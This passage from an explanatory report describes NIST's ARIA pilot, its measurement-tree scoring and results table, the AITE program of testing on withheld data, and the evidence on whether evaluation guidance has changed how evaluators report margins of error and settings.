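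### The ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA program tests how AI applications behave when people use them. NIST says five organizations submitted seven applications to the program's pilot. It published the results in November 2025 as NIST AI 700-2. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a complex system.

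The applications had to perform one or more of three tasks, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. "TV Spoilers" tested whether the application could discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private information. "Meal Planner" tested whether it respected a user's dietary needs, and "Pathfinder" tested whether it confidently gave false travel information. An application that keeps a plot twist secret may still reveal a customer's address, so success on these tasks is only weak evidence about the serious risks.

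NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- **Model testing** used fixed prompts, 16 in all, such as a request for a hamburger recipe suitable for someone with nut allergies.
- **Red teaming** used people who tried to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing** used people who pursued an ordinary goal, such as planning a trip, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations. NIST combined their judgments with the testers' opinions using measurement trees, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines mathematically. The individual answers are the leaves of the tree. Each point above them summarizes the points below it with a chosen function, such as the mean or the maximum, until one score remains at the top.

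The choice of function can change the result. Suppose four answers are 1, 3, 2 and 2, and the evaluator groups them in pairs. Taking the mean at every step gives 2 and 2, and then 2 overall. Taking the maximum gives 3 and 2, and then 3 overall.

In the pilot, every score ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application was not valid and reliable. The overall score was the highest of the scores for the three levels.

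| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

Application C's score of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, where it is the mean of five annotation scores: 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. The application would have scored 4.16 if the top of the tree used a mean instead of a maximum. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores in model testing came from small samples. Field testers were much happier with the application than the annotators were, a disagreement that a single accuracy score would not have shown. Greenberg and colleagues consider several possible reasons for it. The testers may have missed faults, the model may handle single automated prompts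 badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use.

Some parts of the tree were less informative. For example, red-team conversations scored 4.69 for superfluous information in all three applications, even though the applications did different jobs.

NIST (2025) documented the pilot's materials thoroughly. It published the fixed prompts, the testers' instructions and the questionnaires, and it reported that in 111 of 964 annotations, annotators could not decide whether an application had broken a rule. But it identified the applications only by letter, so the results can't help anyone choose a product. The results also have no margins of error. NIST has left methods for calculating these to future work, and Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models.

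The trees covered only validity and reliability, not qualities such as fairness or security. NIST decided which questions measured validity only after testing was over, and plans to do this at the design stage in future. The *ARIA Program Overview* states that ARIA is not meant for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning similar evaluations, which appears in NIST's list of staff publications, *Search Publications by*.

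### Testing on withheld data

NIST publishes the ARIA prompts, so future developers can train on them. For its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program, which NIST (2026) introduced on July 24, organizations instead give NIST datasets that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on each. Developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics.

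AITE began with three tests and the results of one example model. Lower scores are better in all three.

| Test | The model's task | Trials | Score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny electronic devices) | Judge whether an image shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Judge whether all the genetic variants on a list were correctly identified | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.5606 (0.5492 to 0.5721) |
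| Public safety | Judge from three video frames whether an emergency is taking place | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.0688 (0.0309 to 0.104) |

The example model's genome score is worse than that of a program that answers "yes" every time. Such a program would get an average error rate of 0.5, because the metric gives equal weight to false alarms and missed cases.

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the version of each dataset, the metric, the uncertainty and the date NIST received the model. It doesn't give the prompts or settings, and it identifies the model only as "Example Model 1". NIST promises to name the models that developers submit. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, each test also has a published plan.

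Because NIST withholds the data, outsiders can't repeat the test. They can't look for errors in the answer key, as Zhang and colleagues did with public math problems, or check whether a few odd questions decided the ranking. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST will protect both submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material. NIST itself can repeat the test, and its neutrality gives readers some reason to trust the score, but they can verify less than they could with a public benchmark.

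NIST could reduce the problem without releasing the data it still uses. It could release old questions once it replaces them, and let an independent laboratory inspect the answer key under a confidentiality agreement. It could more easily disclose its prompts and settings, since disclosing a setting such as temperature wouldn't expose the data. NIST cautions that a score on these few tasks doesn't predict performance on new ones.

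### Has the guidance changed what evaluators record?

Incomplete records don't show that NIST's guidance has failed. Reuel and colleagues took a snapshot of public results and didn't compare evaluators who had read the guidance with those who hadn't. Their database also includes results from leaderboards that are older than NIST's benchmark guide. To measure the guide's effect, someone would have to compare reports by the same evaluators before and after it came out, and allow for other reasons their habits might have changed.

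CAISI's own reports can be roughly compared with the guidance on margins of error. Its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking gave no margins of error in the table of benchmark scores. The draft benchmark guide, which recommends them, came out in January 2026. In May, CAISI gave margins for its overall ability estimates but not for individual benchmarks, and in July it gave them for nearly every score.

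The timing is consistent with the guidance having helped, but CAISI wrote the guide, so its staff may have put the same ideas into both the guide and the GLM-5.2 report. The GLM-5.2 report cites neither the guide nor NIST's report on statistics, and it omits the number of runs, which the guide covers. Even a clear improvement at CAISI would be weak evidence about companies that had no part in writing the guide.

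The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science states that its July 2026 best-practice document builds "most notably" on the draft NIST AI 800-2. The document adopts NIST's principles for designing a test and repeatedly refers readers to the draft for details. It is the network's first of this kind, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and the network's members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

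The network is more explicit about records than NIST's draft appears to be. It wants evaluators to keep full logs and to note the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. These records would fill most of the gap in item 1 of the checklist. However, the United States belongs to the network, so the document is not an independent endorsement of NIST's advice. It shows only that the advice has reached another set of guidelines. Nobody appears to have checked yet whether evaluators in the member countries follow those guidelines.
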